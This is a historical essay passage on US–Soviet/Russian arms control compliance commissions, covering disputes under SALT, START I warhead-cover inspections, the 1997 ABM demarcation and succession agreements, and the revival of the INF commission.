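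### The commission under attack

Weinberger thought the commission was helping the Soviets get away with violations. He compared it to a carpet that hid them and, according to the former arms control official who wrote in the Los Angeles Times in December 1986, called it "an Orwellian memory hole" in 1985. The official argued that the administration had wrecked the one institution that might confirm or disprove its charges, and that the commission could no longer discuss the type of a Soviet missile or the coding of test data.

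The official claimed too much for the commission, which could not establish facts itself and had not resolved every question of the 1970s. But the complaint about the SS-25 and the coding was fair, because both disputes depended on technical details that specialists could usefully have discussed. One of the first Soviet delegates once told the official over lunch that the commission was "a crystal", holding out his hand as if it held something fragile.

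In their 1985 article *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, Graybeal and Krepon argued that the governments should make more use of the Standing Consultative Commission. They pointed out that neither side had used it to negotiate amendments, although its charter allowed this. They also recognised that it could succeed only when the leaders of both countries wanted a solution. A wider agenda would have given the commissioners more to trade, but it would not have created that political will.

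Despite the violations he had announced, Reagan said in June 1985 that he would give the Soviets more time. He would judge them on whether they corrected the violations, reversed their military build-up and negotiated seriously. Weinberger wanted a firmer response. In November, hours before Reagan left for his first summit with Gorbachev, someone leaked a letter in which Weinberger urged him not to make concessions on arms control (Los Angeles Times' *Advisers' Discord Clouds Reagan's Arrival in Geneva* (1985)). The New York Times printed it in full. An accompanying Pentagon report on Soviet violations soon reached the press too (Lathem's *Cap Cites 22 SALT Breaches*).

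In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)*, Admiral William Crowe (1985) wrote that he understood "the temptation to express US anger in a dramatic fashion", but that the Chiefs would not support extra retaliatory programmes at the expense of planned modernisation. Weinberger nevertheless proposed to the President a package of measures costing roughly $500 million. He acknowledged in *Letter From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to President Reagan* that three of them would break the SALT limits.

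On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the limits in the Interim Agreement and SALT II. The Interim Agreement had expired, and SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The Soviets asked for a special session of the commission, which met in July. The Americans said they would not deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly. They invited the Soviets to show similar restraint, and the Soviets refused. On 28 November the United States exceeded the SALT II limits by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. The ABM Treaty was now the only major agreement left for the commission to oversee.

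Reagan called Soviet violations the primary reason for his decision. The former arms control official thought they were an excuse, because Reagan had condemned SALT II as "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign. Graybeal and Krepon wrote that unresolved compliance problems had contributed to the decision. Their account is the most convincing, because Reagan disliked the treaty but had still observed its limits for more than five years, including two in which he was publicly accusing the Soviets of breaking them.

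### The case for publicity and the case for privacy

In his 1987 directive, Reagan said he expected public briefings to increase understanding of Soviet violations, keep pressure on the Soviets to correct them, build support for American responses, and draw attention to the need for better verification.

The reports gave Congress specific charges and some indication of the evidence behind them. In October 1985 Weinberger showed NATO defence ministers photographs and charts, and several said they found the evidence convincing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Uses Photos, Charts to Tell NATO That Soviets Violate Arms Pacts*. But unlike Weinberger, the ministers concluded that it was all the more important to pursue verifiable arms control.

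The information was also weighted toward violations. When the Senate approved START I in 1992, it asked the President to list Soviet acts of compliance alongside the violations and to compare their military significance. Hafemeister, who had worked on the request, counted 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 on the comparison in the resulting report. Legislators could learn much more from such a report about Soviet cheating than about whether the agreements had been worthwhile.

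There is less evidence that publicity changed Soviet behaviour. In February 1985 Reagan said the Soviets had not adequately explained or corrected any of the matters he had made public a year earlier, and in 1987 he was still saying much the same. The Soviets did improve one practice. Reagan had accused them of giving inadequate notice of a large military exercise in September 1981, and by 1987 he acknowledged that they had since announced every exercise that required notice. But his directive dated the improvement from 1981, more than two years before the first public report.

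The argument for privacy is that a government can quietly stop a questionable activity, but once its rival has publicly called the activity a violation, stopping looks like an admission of guilt. The 1970s cases of the net and the SA-5 radar support this argument, as does Karpov's plea over Krasnoyarsk. But the comparison between the decades is imperfect, because the disputes of the 1980s involved costlier projects and relations between the two countries were worse.

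Publicity may have constrained the United States more than the Soviets it accused. After publicly accusing them of violating SALT II, Reagan found it hard to justify observing the treaty himself, and said he would not allow "a double standard of compliance". The United States also took three years and a change of president to withdraw its charge about nuclear tests after its agencies had split over it. An official who raises a doubtful question in private can drop it with much less embarrassment.

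Yet the commission could still reach agreement after a dispute became public. It settled most of the questions raised at the special session of 1975, despite the leaks beforehand. In February 1985 Reagan said publicly that the Soviets had probably broken the ABM Treaty by testing air-defence and ABM equipment together. Four months later the commission reached its common understanding on operating the two at the same time. But Reagan repeated the charge in 1987, complaining that the Soviets had still not fully met American concerns.

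## The START I commission and the post-Soviet states

Most of the disputes of the 1980s began with something the Americans had observed from a distance. START I, which President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, let each side's inspectors onto the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. It provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, and 82 types of notification, according to a Los Alamos report on the FAS website. The inspection protocol alone had 18 sections and 12 annexes, as FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* notes.

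Because the treaty had so many rules, the two sides mostly disagreed about how to carry them out. The U.S. Department of Defense lists the agreements of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission up to number 55. They cover matters such as the weight of inspectors' equipment, the use of satellite receivers and the types of aircraft that could bring inspectors in. The American delegation's closing statements, beginning with the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), deal with many similar details. In one case, Russian inspectors had come across an undeclared dummy Poseidon missile that had stood at a museum in the Washington Navy Yard since 1980, and the Americans promised to add it to the treaty's list of display items.

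### What the commission could do

Article XV of START I set up the commission, and the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* contains its rules. They were stricter than those of the Standing Consultative Commission. A government had 14 days to answer a request for a session, which had to open within 30 days of the date proposed. Each side listed its questions in advance, and the commission could take up a new question during the session only if the other side agreed.

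For an urgent concern about compliance, a government could call a special session:

1. The complaining government described its concern, named the kind of weapon involved and proposed a date. It could also propose a way to settle the matter, such as a visit "with special right of access" to the suspect site.
2. The accused government had seven days to accept the date or offer another, no more than ten days later. It could also accept the visit or suggest a different method.
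3. Either government could ask for more information, which the other had to answer within seven days.
4. If they agreed on a visit or another method, they could skip the session. Otherwise it could last up to 30 days.

These deadlines ensured a prompt meeting, but the accused government could still refuse the visit.

The commission's work was confidential, but documents recording its agreements were not, unless the parties decided otherwise. The parties kept some confidential, such as the third agreement, which corrected the coordinates of sites. In the 1970s, by contrast, the dismantling procedures had stayed secret for years.

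Article XV also let the parties agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". They could change the commission's protocol without using the treaty's amendment procedure, provided the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. The titles of their agreements show that they also used the commission to revise the rules on inspections, notifications and the destruction of missiles. A new aircraft or measuring device therefore did not require another ratification.

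The treaty also left the commission some harder questions, including how many warheads to count on a new type of missile. Under the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, the parties took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down to get the minimum number of warheads. For a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a reentry vehicle of 150 kilograms, the result is 400 ÷ 150 = 2.67, so the missile would count as carrying at least two warheads. If the front section was of a fundamentally new design, the parties had to agree in the commission whether this rule applied.

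### One Soviet party becomes four

The protocol applied provisionally from signature, so the commission could start work before the treaty took effect in 1994. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* opens with a text dated 19 December 1991 on parking sites for railway missile launchers. Within two weeks the Soviet Union had dissolved, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

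On 23 May 1992 the United States, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine signed the *Lisbon Protocol*. The four post-Soviet states took over the Soviet Union's obligations in START I, and Article IV gave each of them a place in the commission. In the commission's first agreement, on 23 October 1992, the five governments settled how they would work together there. That agreement became the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol*. The ABM and INF treaties also raised the question of which states would succeed the Soviet Union.

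Waiting for all five parties to sign each agreement could easily have stalled the commission, which dealt with small matters. Under the new rules, two parties could sign an agreement as long as one was the United States. The United States then sent the text to the absent parties, which had 30 days to accept it or explain their objections. A party that did neither was considered to have consented. A party that objected had to attend the next session unless the objection had been resolved by then.

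An agreement still took effect only when all five parties had consented, so each kept a veto, but an absent party had to act to use it. A government that had signed the agreement could require the absent parties to reply expressly if it gave its reasons. While waiting for their consent, the signatories could observe the agreement temporarily, provided it did not change any party's rights or obligations under the treaty. A joint statement assured the absent parties that they would not have to carry out the practical work or answer for the signatories' failures.

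The parties used these rules almost immediately. In November 1992 the United States, Russia and Ukraine initialled three joint statements without Belarus or Kazakhstan, and the following April the United States and Russia initialled two more on their own. By October 2005 Belarus was sending one diplomat and Kazakhstan two, all from their missions in Geneva, according to a leaked delegation list published by the New Zealand news site Scoop (2005). In the last agreement in the available record, signed on 21 October 2009, the United States and Russia set terms for ending American monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory and left the other three to consent afterwards, according to Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009).

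The new parties mattered more when their own weapons were at stake. In December 2000 the commission finished the documents that let Ukraine destroy its SS-24 missiles in phases, after what the Ukrainian delegation called "a lengthy and intensive negotiating process". The subject was related to a separate dispute about the American Peacekeeper missile. The United States believed it had to destroy only the first stage, while Russia wanted the whole missile destroyed. Both countries recorded their positions, and the dispute did not delay Ukraine's agreement.

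The commission kept its two-sided structure for compliance complaints. The United States could call a special session about any of the four successor states, and any of them could call one about the United States, but the successor states could not call one about each other. All five parties could attend, and every request and reply had to go to all of them, so the other three states learned of any complaint between the United States and Russia.

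### The covers over the warheads

START I assigned each type of missile a set number of warheads. Inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more than that number, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. They did this by viewing the front section, which holds the reentry vehicles. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, the inspected side could prepare the front section for viewing, and both sides used covers. The covers protected warhead design secrets but could also hide an extra warhead.

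By 1997 the Russians were complaining about how the Americans presented two land-based missiles. American crews lifted parts of a safety screen on the Minuteman III, which counted as carrying three warheads, and loosened its soft covers so that they draped over the reentry vehicles and showed their rough shape. For the Peacekeeper, the Americans supplied a photograph of the arrangement the Russians had questioned and promised to use that arrangement every time. They maintained that they had been complying all along, as they had in the 1970s dispute over the Minuteman shelters.

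The Trident II, a submarine missile that counted as carrying eight warheads, needed a more elaborate solution because it had a hard cover. In February 2005 the Americans demonstrated the cover at their submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. On 9 November, the date given by Scoop (2005), the American delegation set out a procedure for later inspections, which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005):

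1. American staff measured the distance between the top of the cover and the top of the missile's third-stage motor. They did this twice, each time in front of a different pair of inspectors.
2. Both measurements had to be within three centimetres of the figure from the demonstration, which was 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the missile's configuration.
3. If the average was also within that margin, the inspectors recorded that they had "indirectly confirmed" that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles.

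The Russians still could not see the warheads, but if the cover sat just as it had in the demonstration, there was presumably no extra room underneath.

The Americans had a similar problem with the Russian SS-25, which was supposed to carry one warhead. According to WikiLeaks' *cable 05GENEVA2734* (2005), the Russians said in November 2005 that they had modelled their planned demonstration on the Trident one. They held it in February 2006, and the parties completed a procedure on 23 May 2007. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) required inspectors to measure the cover in four places and compare the results with those from the demonstration, allowing a difference of 5 per cent.

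After the inspectors measured the cover, a crew might take it apart or substitute another before the viewing. The Russians would therefore thread a wire cable through the rear part of the cover and tie a cord to it. The inspectors would put their own seals on both, watch the ends of the cord during their 15-minute viewing, and check the seals again afterwards. The arrangement would become final 30 days after the first inspection, unless the Americans reported that they still could not confirm the number of warheads.

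Both governments wanted to protect their own warhead designs and inspect the other's missiles, which probably made it easier to agree on similar methods, but agreement took a long time. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) describes consultations in 2003 on "longstanding" concerns, including the inability to confirm how many warheads certain Russian missiles carried. Some dated from the treaty's first year.

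### Mobile launchers without shelters

The SS-25 was carried on a road-mobile launcher, which was harder to track than a silo. START I therefore assigned each deployed launcher to a declared restricted area. By 1999 Russia was short of money and had not finished the shelters for two of these areas, at Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola. It kept the nine launchers from each in the bases' maintenance facilities instead.

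In June 1999 Russia proposed a way for the Americans to check the launchers where they actually were, and the United States accepted it as a temporary measure on 2 August 2000. Whenever the Americans inspected a maintenance facility, they could inspect the structures in the corresponding restricted area at the same time. Without simultaneous inspections, Russia could have shown them nine launchers in the maintenance facility while hiding more in the restricted area.

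The United States planned to review progress after about two years. It said that the arrangement set no precedent and that it would end the arrangement if Russia started housing other launchers outside their areas. By August 2005 the State Department reported that Russia had resolved the concern.

### The red box

The commission could also help the governments get around a rule. START I prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ substantially from the old ones. But Podvig and Woolf explain that Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and that the only land-based long-range missile Russia still produced was the single-warhead SS-27. In 2007 Russia tested an SS-27 with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

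Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have been a violation. It was arguably militarily significant, since it would let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. Yet the United States never raised it as a compliance concern. Inspectors could not tell the two missiles apart, so in December 2007 the commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. The U.S. Department of Defense text specifies that the one test launcher the Russians had converted became an RS-24 launcher when it first left the building where they had converted it.

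The United States helped Russia pass off an old missile as a new one, though in the 1980s it had publicly accused the Soviet Union of doing the reverse with the SS-25. Podvig and Woolf infer that Washington made a political decision to let the matter go. This is the most likely explanation, because the red box did not make the missile a new type.

### What was still unresolved in 2009

The State Department reported in July 2010 that "a number of long-standing compliance issues" were still unresolved in the commission when START I expired on 5 December 2009 (Arms Control Association, 2010). The public version of the report did not describe them. Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, said both sides had agreed to keep them confidential (The Moscow Times, 2010). She called them minor and technical.

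Besides the problems with warhead inspections and SS-25 launchers, the 2005 report alleged that Russia had failed to provide some missile-test data, had not properly declared certain mobile launchers, and had stopped inspectors from measuring some missile containers. The 2010 report listed disputes over mobile missiles and warhead inspections as resolved, according to the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance* (2010). The test data and the containers may therefore have been among the unresolved issues, although in June 2005 the commission had reached an agreement on inspecting containers.

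Russia was less discreet. On 7 August 2010 its Foreign Ministry published its own complaints, which Collina and Crail (2010) describe in *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. It complained that the United States had converted five ICBM silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch missile-defence interceptors. It also complained that the United States had converted B-1 bombers to carry only conventional weapons without proving to Russia's satisfaction that it could not convert them back. The grievance over the silos dated back to at least 31 May 2005, when all five delegations discussed them, according to *cable 05GENEVA1363* (2005), published by WikiLeaks.

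Gottemoeller had said in July that neither side had ever accused the other of violating START. That is hard to reconcile with the Russian report, which called the silo conversions "contrary to the provisions of the treaty". But there is little sign that such disputes damaged START I itself. The United States found that Russia had stayed within the treaty's central limits for all 15 years, and neither country left early.

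The disputes caused more trouble for the next treaty, New START, which the Senate was considering that summer. Senator John McCain cited the unresolved issues as a reason for concern about Russia. The Washington Times (2010) called them "START violations", though the sentence it quoted from the report mentioned only unresolved issues. Because the details were confidential, Gottemoeller could do little more than assure the public that the issues were minor, much as Buchheim had in 1979.

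The negotiators of New START had already dealt with some of these problems. They banned further conversions of ICBM silos for interceptors largely because of the Russian complaint, according to Collina and Crail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that the negotiators also required each covered reentry vehicle to have its own cover, so that inspectors could count the covers.

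## Adapting the ABM Treaty to new technology

The START I commission could revise inspection procedures without another ratification. The Standing Consultative Commission had a harder task, because the ABM Treaty had no end date and the technology it limited kept improving. Between 1978 and 1997, the commission produced four texts about one phrase in the treaty, "tested in an ABM mode". The later texts made such large changes that the US Senate demanded a vote on them.

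### An undefined test

Article VI barred both sides from giving air-defence and other equipment the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or testing it "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not explain what such a test was, how to judge a weapon's ability, or which missiles counted as strategic. The United States had announced a definition of such a test in April 1972, which later helped the Soviets defend the SA-5 radar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), that definition counted an interceptor as tested in an ABM mode if a crew fired it at a target that flew like a strategic missile, fired it alongside an ABM test at the same test range, or sent it higher than an anti-aircraft missile needed to go.

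That year John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, suggested to senators that air-defence tests should use targets no faster than about 2 kilometres a second and intercept them no higher than about 40 kilometres. American officials later treated a test beyond those figures as needing closer review, but not as an automatic violation.

### The texts of 1978 and 1985

On 1 November 1978 Buchheim and Ustinov, the two commissioners, initialled the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*, which finally defined the phrase. It treated a target that flew like a strategic missile as if it were one. The definition had three parts:

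- An interceptor had been tested in an ABM mode if an ABM radar had guided it against a strategic missile, even if it missed. It also counted if it had flown from an ABM launcher under an ABM radar's guidance.
- A launcher counted if it had fired an ABM interceptor.
- A radar counted if it had guided an ABM interceptor, or had tracked a strategic missile while working with another radar that was guiding one.

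The definition was partly circular, since an interceptor could count as an ABM interceptor because an ABM radar had guided it, and a radar could count as an ABM radar because it had guided an ABM interceptor. This was adequate for 1970s equipment but would have been less useful for a defence made of unfamiliar components. The commissioners knew this, and left interceptors that could work without an ABM radar for "additional discussion and agreement".

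The statement exempted radars for early warning, space tracking and verification, and those that only recorded weapons tests. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) and the matching *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978) confined the most powerful phased-array recording radars to ABM test ranges. The commissioners also exempted a radar that was doing its ordinary job when a missile happened to pass through its view. Such a case could be hard to tell from a deliberate test, so they agreed to bring doubtful cases back to the commission.

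The rules for air-defence radars were stricter. Each side could still use them at an ABM test range to watch for aircraft and keep the range safe, but not to take measurements of strategic missiles. This ban ruled out one of the two explanations the Soviets had given for the SA-5 radar. Both sides also promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time.

The statement loosened the treaty's rules most for the test ranges themselves, in practice reducing agreement to little more than notification. The treaty required any new range to be "additionally agreed". Under the 1978 statement, a government could start building a new range, notify the other side within 30 days and answer its questions, after which the range would count as agreed.

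The ban on simultaneous testing had a weakness, because the owner of an air-defence radar running during a missile launch could say it was guarding the range and not taking part in a test. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) therefore banned simultaneous operation, whatever the reason. From 6 June 1985, neither side would fire strategic missiles towards a test range, or ABM interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating.

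The one exception was that crews could turn on their air defences if a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch, but their government then had to report the circumstances within 30 days. The new rule should have been easier to check, because detecting that a radar is on is easier than finding out why. It was also easy to follow, since a range commander could usually switch the radars off for a launch.

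The United States announced the understanding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. But it still kept the 1978 definition classified in April 2000, though the text is now public.

### Defences against shorter-range missiles

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and allied forces in Saudi Arabia. American Patriot air-defence missiles had limited success against them, and interest grew in better "theatre" missile defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences as long as they complied with Article VI.

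Strategic and theatre missiles overlapped in range. The 1972 agreements treated land-based missiles as strategic if they could fly 5,500 kilometres, but they also covered a Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-5, with a range of 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, that could fly 3,500 kilometres. If the threshold was still 1,400 kilometres, a defence against the CSS-2 would count as an ABM system.

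Speed offered a better dividing line, because a missile has to travel faster to fly farther. The CSS-2 reportedly reached about 5 kilometres a second and modern strategic missiles at least 7. But a defence that can stop the slower missile may still work against the faster one, with less time to respond. A radar that detects a warhead 500 kilometres away, flying straight towards it, gives the defenders 100 seconds at 5 kilometres a second and about 71 seconds at 7.

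The two governments therefore wanted different rules. When the Clinton administration opened talks in 1993, it proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if it had been shown to be able to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia feared that the United States would use theatre defences against Russian strategic missiles, and argued that a system might be able to intercept such missiles without having been tested against one, so it wanted to limit interceptor speed to 3 kilometres a second. It also wanted limits on radar power and on the number and location of each side's deployments.

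The speed limit would have allowed the US Army's main new system, THAAD, whose interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres a second. But it would have ruled out the Navy's options for defending wide areas, which needed interceptors flying at 4 kilometres a second or more. In 1994 the Americans offered to accept the limit for land-based interceptors and some naval ones if they could test faster naval interceptors up to six times a year, but the two sides could not agree.

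The talks in the commission then stopped for the first half of 1995. Republicans had won control of Congress and wanted them suspended. Twenty-two Republican senators complained that the growing list of performance limits would turn the ABM Treaty into "an ABM/TMD treaty" (TMD means theatre missile defence). The administration went back to limiting the speed of the targets but not that of the interceptors.

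In May, Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed on principles that allowed each country to have effective theatre defences, as long as they did not pose a "realistic threat" to the other's strategic forces. The Americans then suggested using 3 kilometres a second to separate slower systems from faster ones, without banning the faster ones.

That made a partial agreement possible. By June 1996 the commission had a preliminary text on the slower systems, and each side would keep judging for itself whether its faster ones complied, according to the official notice *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996). Russia was still asking for limits on the faster interceptors and a ban on space-based sensors that could guide them. At Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the outline of a deal, which they set out in their *Joint Statement* (1997). The commission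 finished the drafting in August.

### What the 1997 texts allowed

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the resulting agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. The table compares the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), on slower systems, with its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), on faster ones.

| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
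|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s, with no upper limit |
| Target speed in tests | Up to 5 km/s | Up to 5 km/s |
| Target range in tests | Up to 3,500 km | Up to 3,500 km |
| Space-based interceptors | Not covered | Banned |
| Legal result | System complies with Article VI | No agreed answer; Article VI still applies, and the parties consult in the commission |

A system that met the first set of conditions was automatically legal. A faster system had to stay within the same test limits, but doing so did not settle whether it complied with the treaty. The treaty's general ban on giving it the ability to counter strategic missiles still applied, as did the 1978 definition.

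Russia did not get the other limits it wanted, but the parties agreed to exchange information about their tests and their more advanced systems. Each also issued a statement of its plans, saying, for example, that it did not intend to develop land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres a second or naval ones faster than 4.5, or to test against targets with multiple warheads. These statements were not bans, so a government could change its plans, though the others could then question it in the commission.

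The United States maintained that each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied, and it declared the Navy's wide-area system legal after its own review. Some Russian observers thought that both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system. In the Arms Control Association's *Taking a Closer Look at the 'Demarcation' Agreements*, a letter, Lisbeth Gronlund, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that nothing in the text supported the American claim. She called the second statement "really an agreement to keep talking".

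Russia had not approved the Navy's system, as Gronlund said, but the text required only consultation, not Russian approval, and each government had always made its own judgments under the treaty. After four years of talks, the two sides were therefore little closer to agreeing on the systems that worried Russia most.

### The case for and against precise definitions

The American government wanted precise limits so it could build theatre defences without constant disputes over compliance. FAS had argued for numerical thresholds in 1987, when the dispute was about lasers and other new technologies. It thought that limiting any device above a set capability would work better than arguing over broad categories. Earlier disputes support this view. The commission could do little about the SS-19 without an agreed definition of a heavy missile, and the lack of a technical test for space-tracking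 radars helped the Soviets defend their radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Graybeal's argument for keeping the ban on concealment vague also counts against setting exact limits on weapons, because engineers who know a limit can design right up to it. The First Agreed Statement would allow a country to build an interceptor that flew at 2.9 kilometres a second, give it a very powerful radar and deploy it in large numbers.

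The drafters closed some of the easier loopholes. If a government fired a missile at a ballistic target even once, the missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so the government could not fly it slowly against targets and at full speed in other tests. But the limit applied to demonstrated speed, so a missile that could fly faster but never had would still qualify.

Some critics thought the "realistic threat" principle was looser than the treaty. Article VI banned giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile, but under the new principle a government could argue that its defences were acceptable because they could not stop enough of the other side's missiles to matter. Critics on the other side of the debate feared that American officials would "dumb down" their own systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

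The American instructions for the 1988 treaty review, reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, required officials to judge a radar's role together with the other systems around it. A precise limit therefore works best when it covers something the other side can observe, such as the speed of a target in a test. It is a poor substitute for a broader rule about what a whole system can do. The 1997 negotiators kept such a rule for the faster systems but gave it up for the slower ones.

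### Which states inherited the treaty

The commission also had to settle which state or states had replaced the Soviet Union as a party to the treaty. Russia was the obvious candidate, but much of the Soviet missile-warning and test network was now outside its borders. Ukraine had two early-warning radars, Latvia and Azerbaijan had one each, and Kazakhstan had one as well as an ABM test range. Russia had also started building a new radar in Belarus. If Russia were the only successor, that radar would break the siting rule from the Krasnoyarsk dispute because it would be outside Russian territory.

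The United States proposed letting any former Soviet republic join the treaty. The Defense Department had wanted fewer members, in case Washington later needed to renegotiate the treaty, but the White House sided with the State Department. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part. The *Memorandum of Understanding* of September 1997 named these four as the Soviet Union's successors, as the Lisbon Protocol had done for START I.

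The 1997 memorandum on succession to the ABM Treaty treated the combined territory of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as one country under the radar rule. The four states could have only one ABM site among them, and if they used it to defend a capital, that capital still had to be Moscow. They could transfer ABM equipment to each other and keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries agreed.

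American critics feared that the three new members would side with Russia and outvote the United States four to one. The administration replied that these smaller states had their own interests and had not complicated the talks so far. No vote in the commission had ever bound the United States, so the greater risk was that the United States would need more governments' consent to change the treaty.

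### Clarification or amendment

Under its charter, the commission could "consider" proposals to amend the treaty but not adopt them. It could also agree on what the treaty's existing words meant. The 1985 understanding took effect the day the commissioners signed it. If the 1997 texts were also clarifications, the President could approve them without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty amendment requires.

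The Clinton administration took this position when the talks on theatre defences began. Many members of Congress disagreed. In the defence act for fiscal year 1995, Congress declared that no substantive change to the ABM Treaty would bind the United States without the Senate's consent. A year later, it defined the tests that would bring a system under the treaty as those against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres.

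By 1996 the administration had admitted that the agreement on slower systems would substantively change the treaty, but it suggested that Congress had already approved the change by writing the same figures into law. Opponents answered that the figures were only part of the deal and that Congress had not seen the rest. In March 1997 the administration agreed to submit the agreements on theatre defences to the Senate.

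The administration resisted a Senate vote on the succession memorandum for longer. It said that deciding which states inherit a treaty was the President's job, and that the memorandum kept the original limits. Opponents replied that the memorandum gave new states rights and obligations and redrew the territory to which the treaty applied. The House tried to withhold the commission's funding until the President promised the Senate a vote. The final law withheld the money only until he explained his legal reasoning, which he did in November 1996.

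The Senate then increased the pressure. It would approve changes to a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe only if it received the memorandum. The administration lacked the votes to remove this condition and gave way in May 1997, according to the Arms Control Association.

The Senate had the stronger argument on theatre defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* objected that the texts imposed restrictions that were not in the original treaty, while arms control supporters objected that they allowed defences the treaty had banned. Both objections had some basis. The first statement automatically cleared a whole class of weapons, and the second added specific limits on testing faster ones. The 1985 understanding had also created a new duty, but it covered only when crews at test ranges had to switch off their equipment.

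The administration had a stronger case on succession, because the memorandum largely restored the 1972 arrangement and the Senate had not asked to review how former Soviet states joined the INF Treaty. Some senators hoped to end the ABM Treaty and wanted a vote on the memorandum because it would open a debate on the whole treaty. Some of the treaty's supporters also wanted a vote, to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

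### Why the package never took effect

The memorandum and the two statements could take effect only after all five governments had ratified or approved the memorandum. Unlike in the START I commission, silence did not count as consent, so any of the five could block the package by doing nothing. Ukraine ratified the memorandum, as the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU* reports. Clinton said he would send the package to the Senate only after the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further nuclear cuts.

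The parliament did so in April 2000, but by then the administration wanted a much bigger change. In January it had asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty so that the United States could defend its whole territory against a small missile attack, starting with a site in Alaska and up to 100 interceptors. The package was still pending when George W. Bush became president in January 2001.

Bush wanted to be free of the treaty altogether. In July 2001 a Pentagon review group warned that some planned tests might violate it, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*. Two of its examples were using ship-based radars to track long-range targets and using ABM and other radars together. Both raised the kind of question the commission had been trying to settle since the 1970s. The Pentagon said it would postpone or change the tests if necessary. Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, discussed the treaty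 several times that year, but Putin wanted to preserve it or at least keep some limits.

On 13 December 2001 Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that he notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics. But the memorandum that would have made all four of them parties to the treaty had never taken effect. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, which left the Standing Consultative Commission, created under Article XIII, with no arms limits to oversee.

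## The INF commission and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty outlasted the ABM Treaty by seventeen years, but its Special Verification Commission did not meet for thirteen of them. The governments revived it in November 2016 to discuss the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile that the United States said violated the treaty. The dispute remained unresolved after two sessions, and the treaty ended in August 2019. In its early years, however, the commission had been busy and useful.

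### A commission that met on request

Under Article XIII the commission met only when either side asked, whereas the Standing Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year. At first the difference didn't matter, because inspectors were already working in both countries and needed rules. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, the commission opened its first session in Geneva on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty took effect. It agreed to apply provisionally inspection procedures that the two delegations had drafted that spring.

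The treaty included little detail on how the commission should work. Steven Steiner, the American representative, and Mikhail Strel'tsov, the Soviet one, set its procedures in a memorandum they signed on 20 December 1988. They would take turns as chair and could set up working groups of experts. As in the later START I commission, the work was confidential but the agreed documents were not, unless both sides wanted them kept secret.

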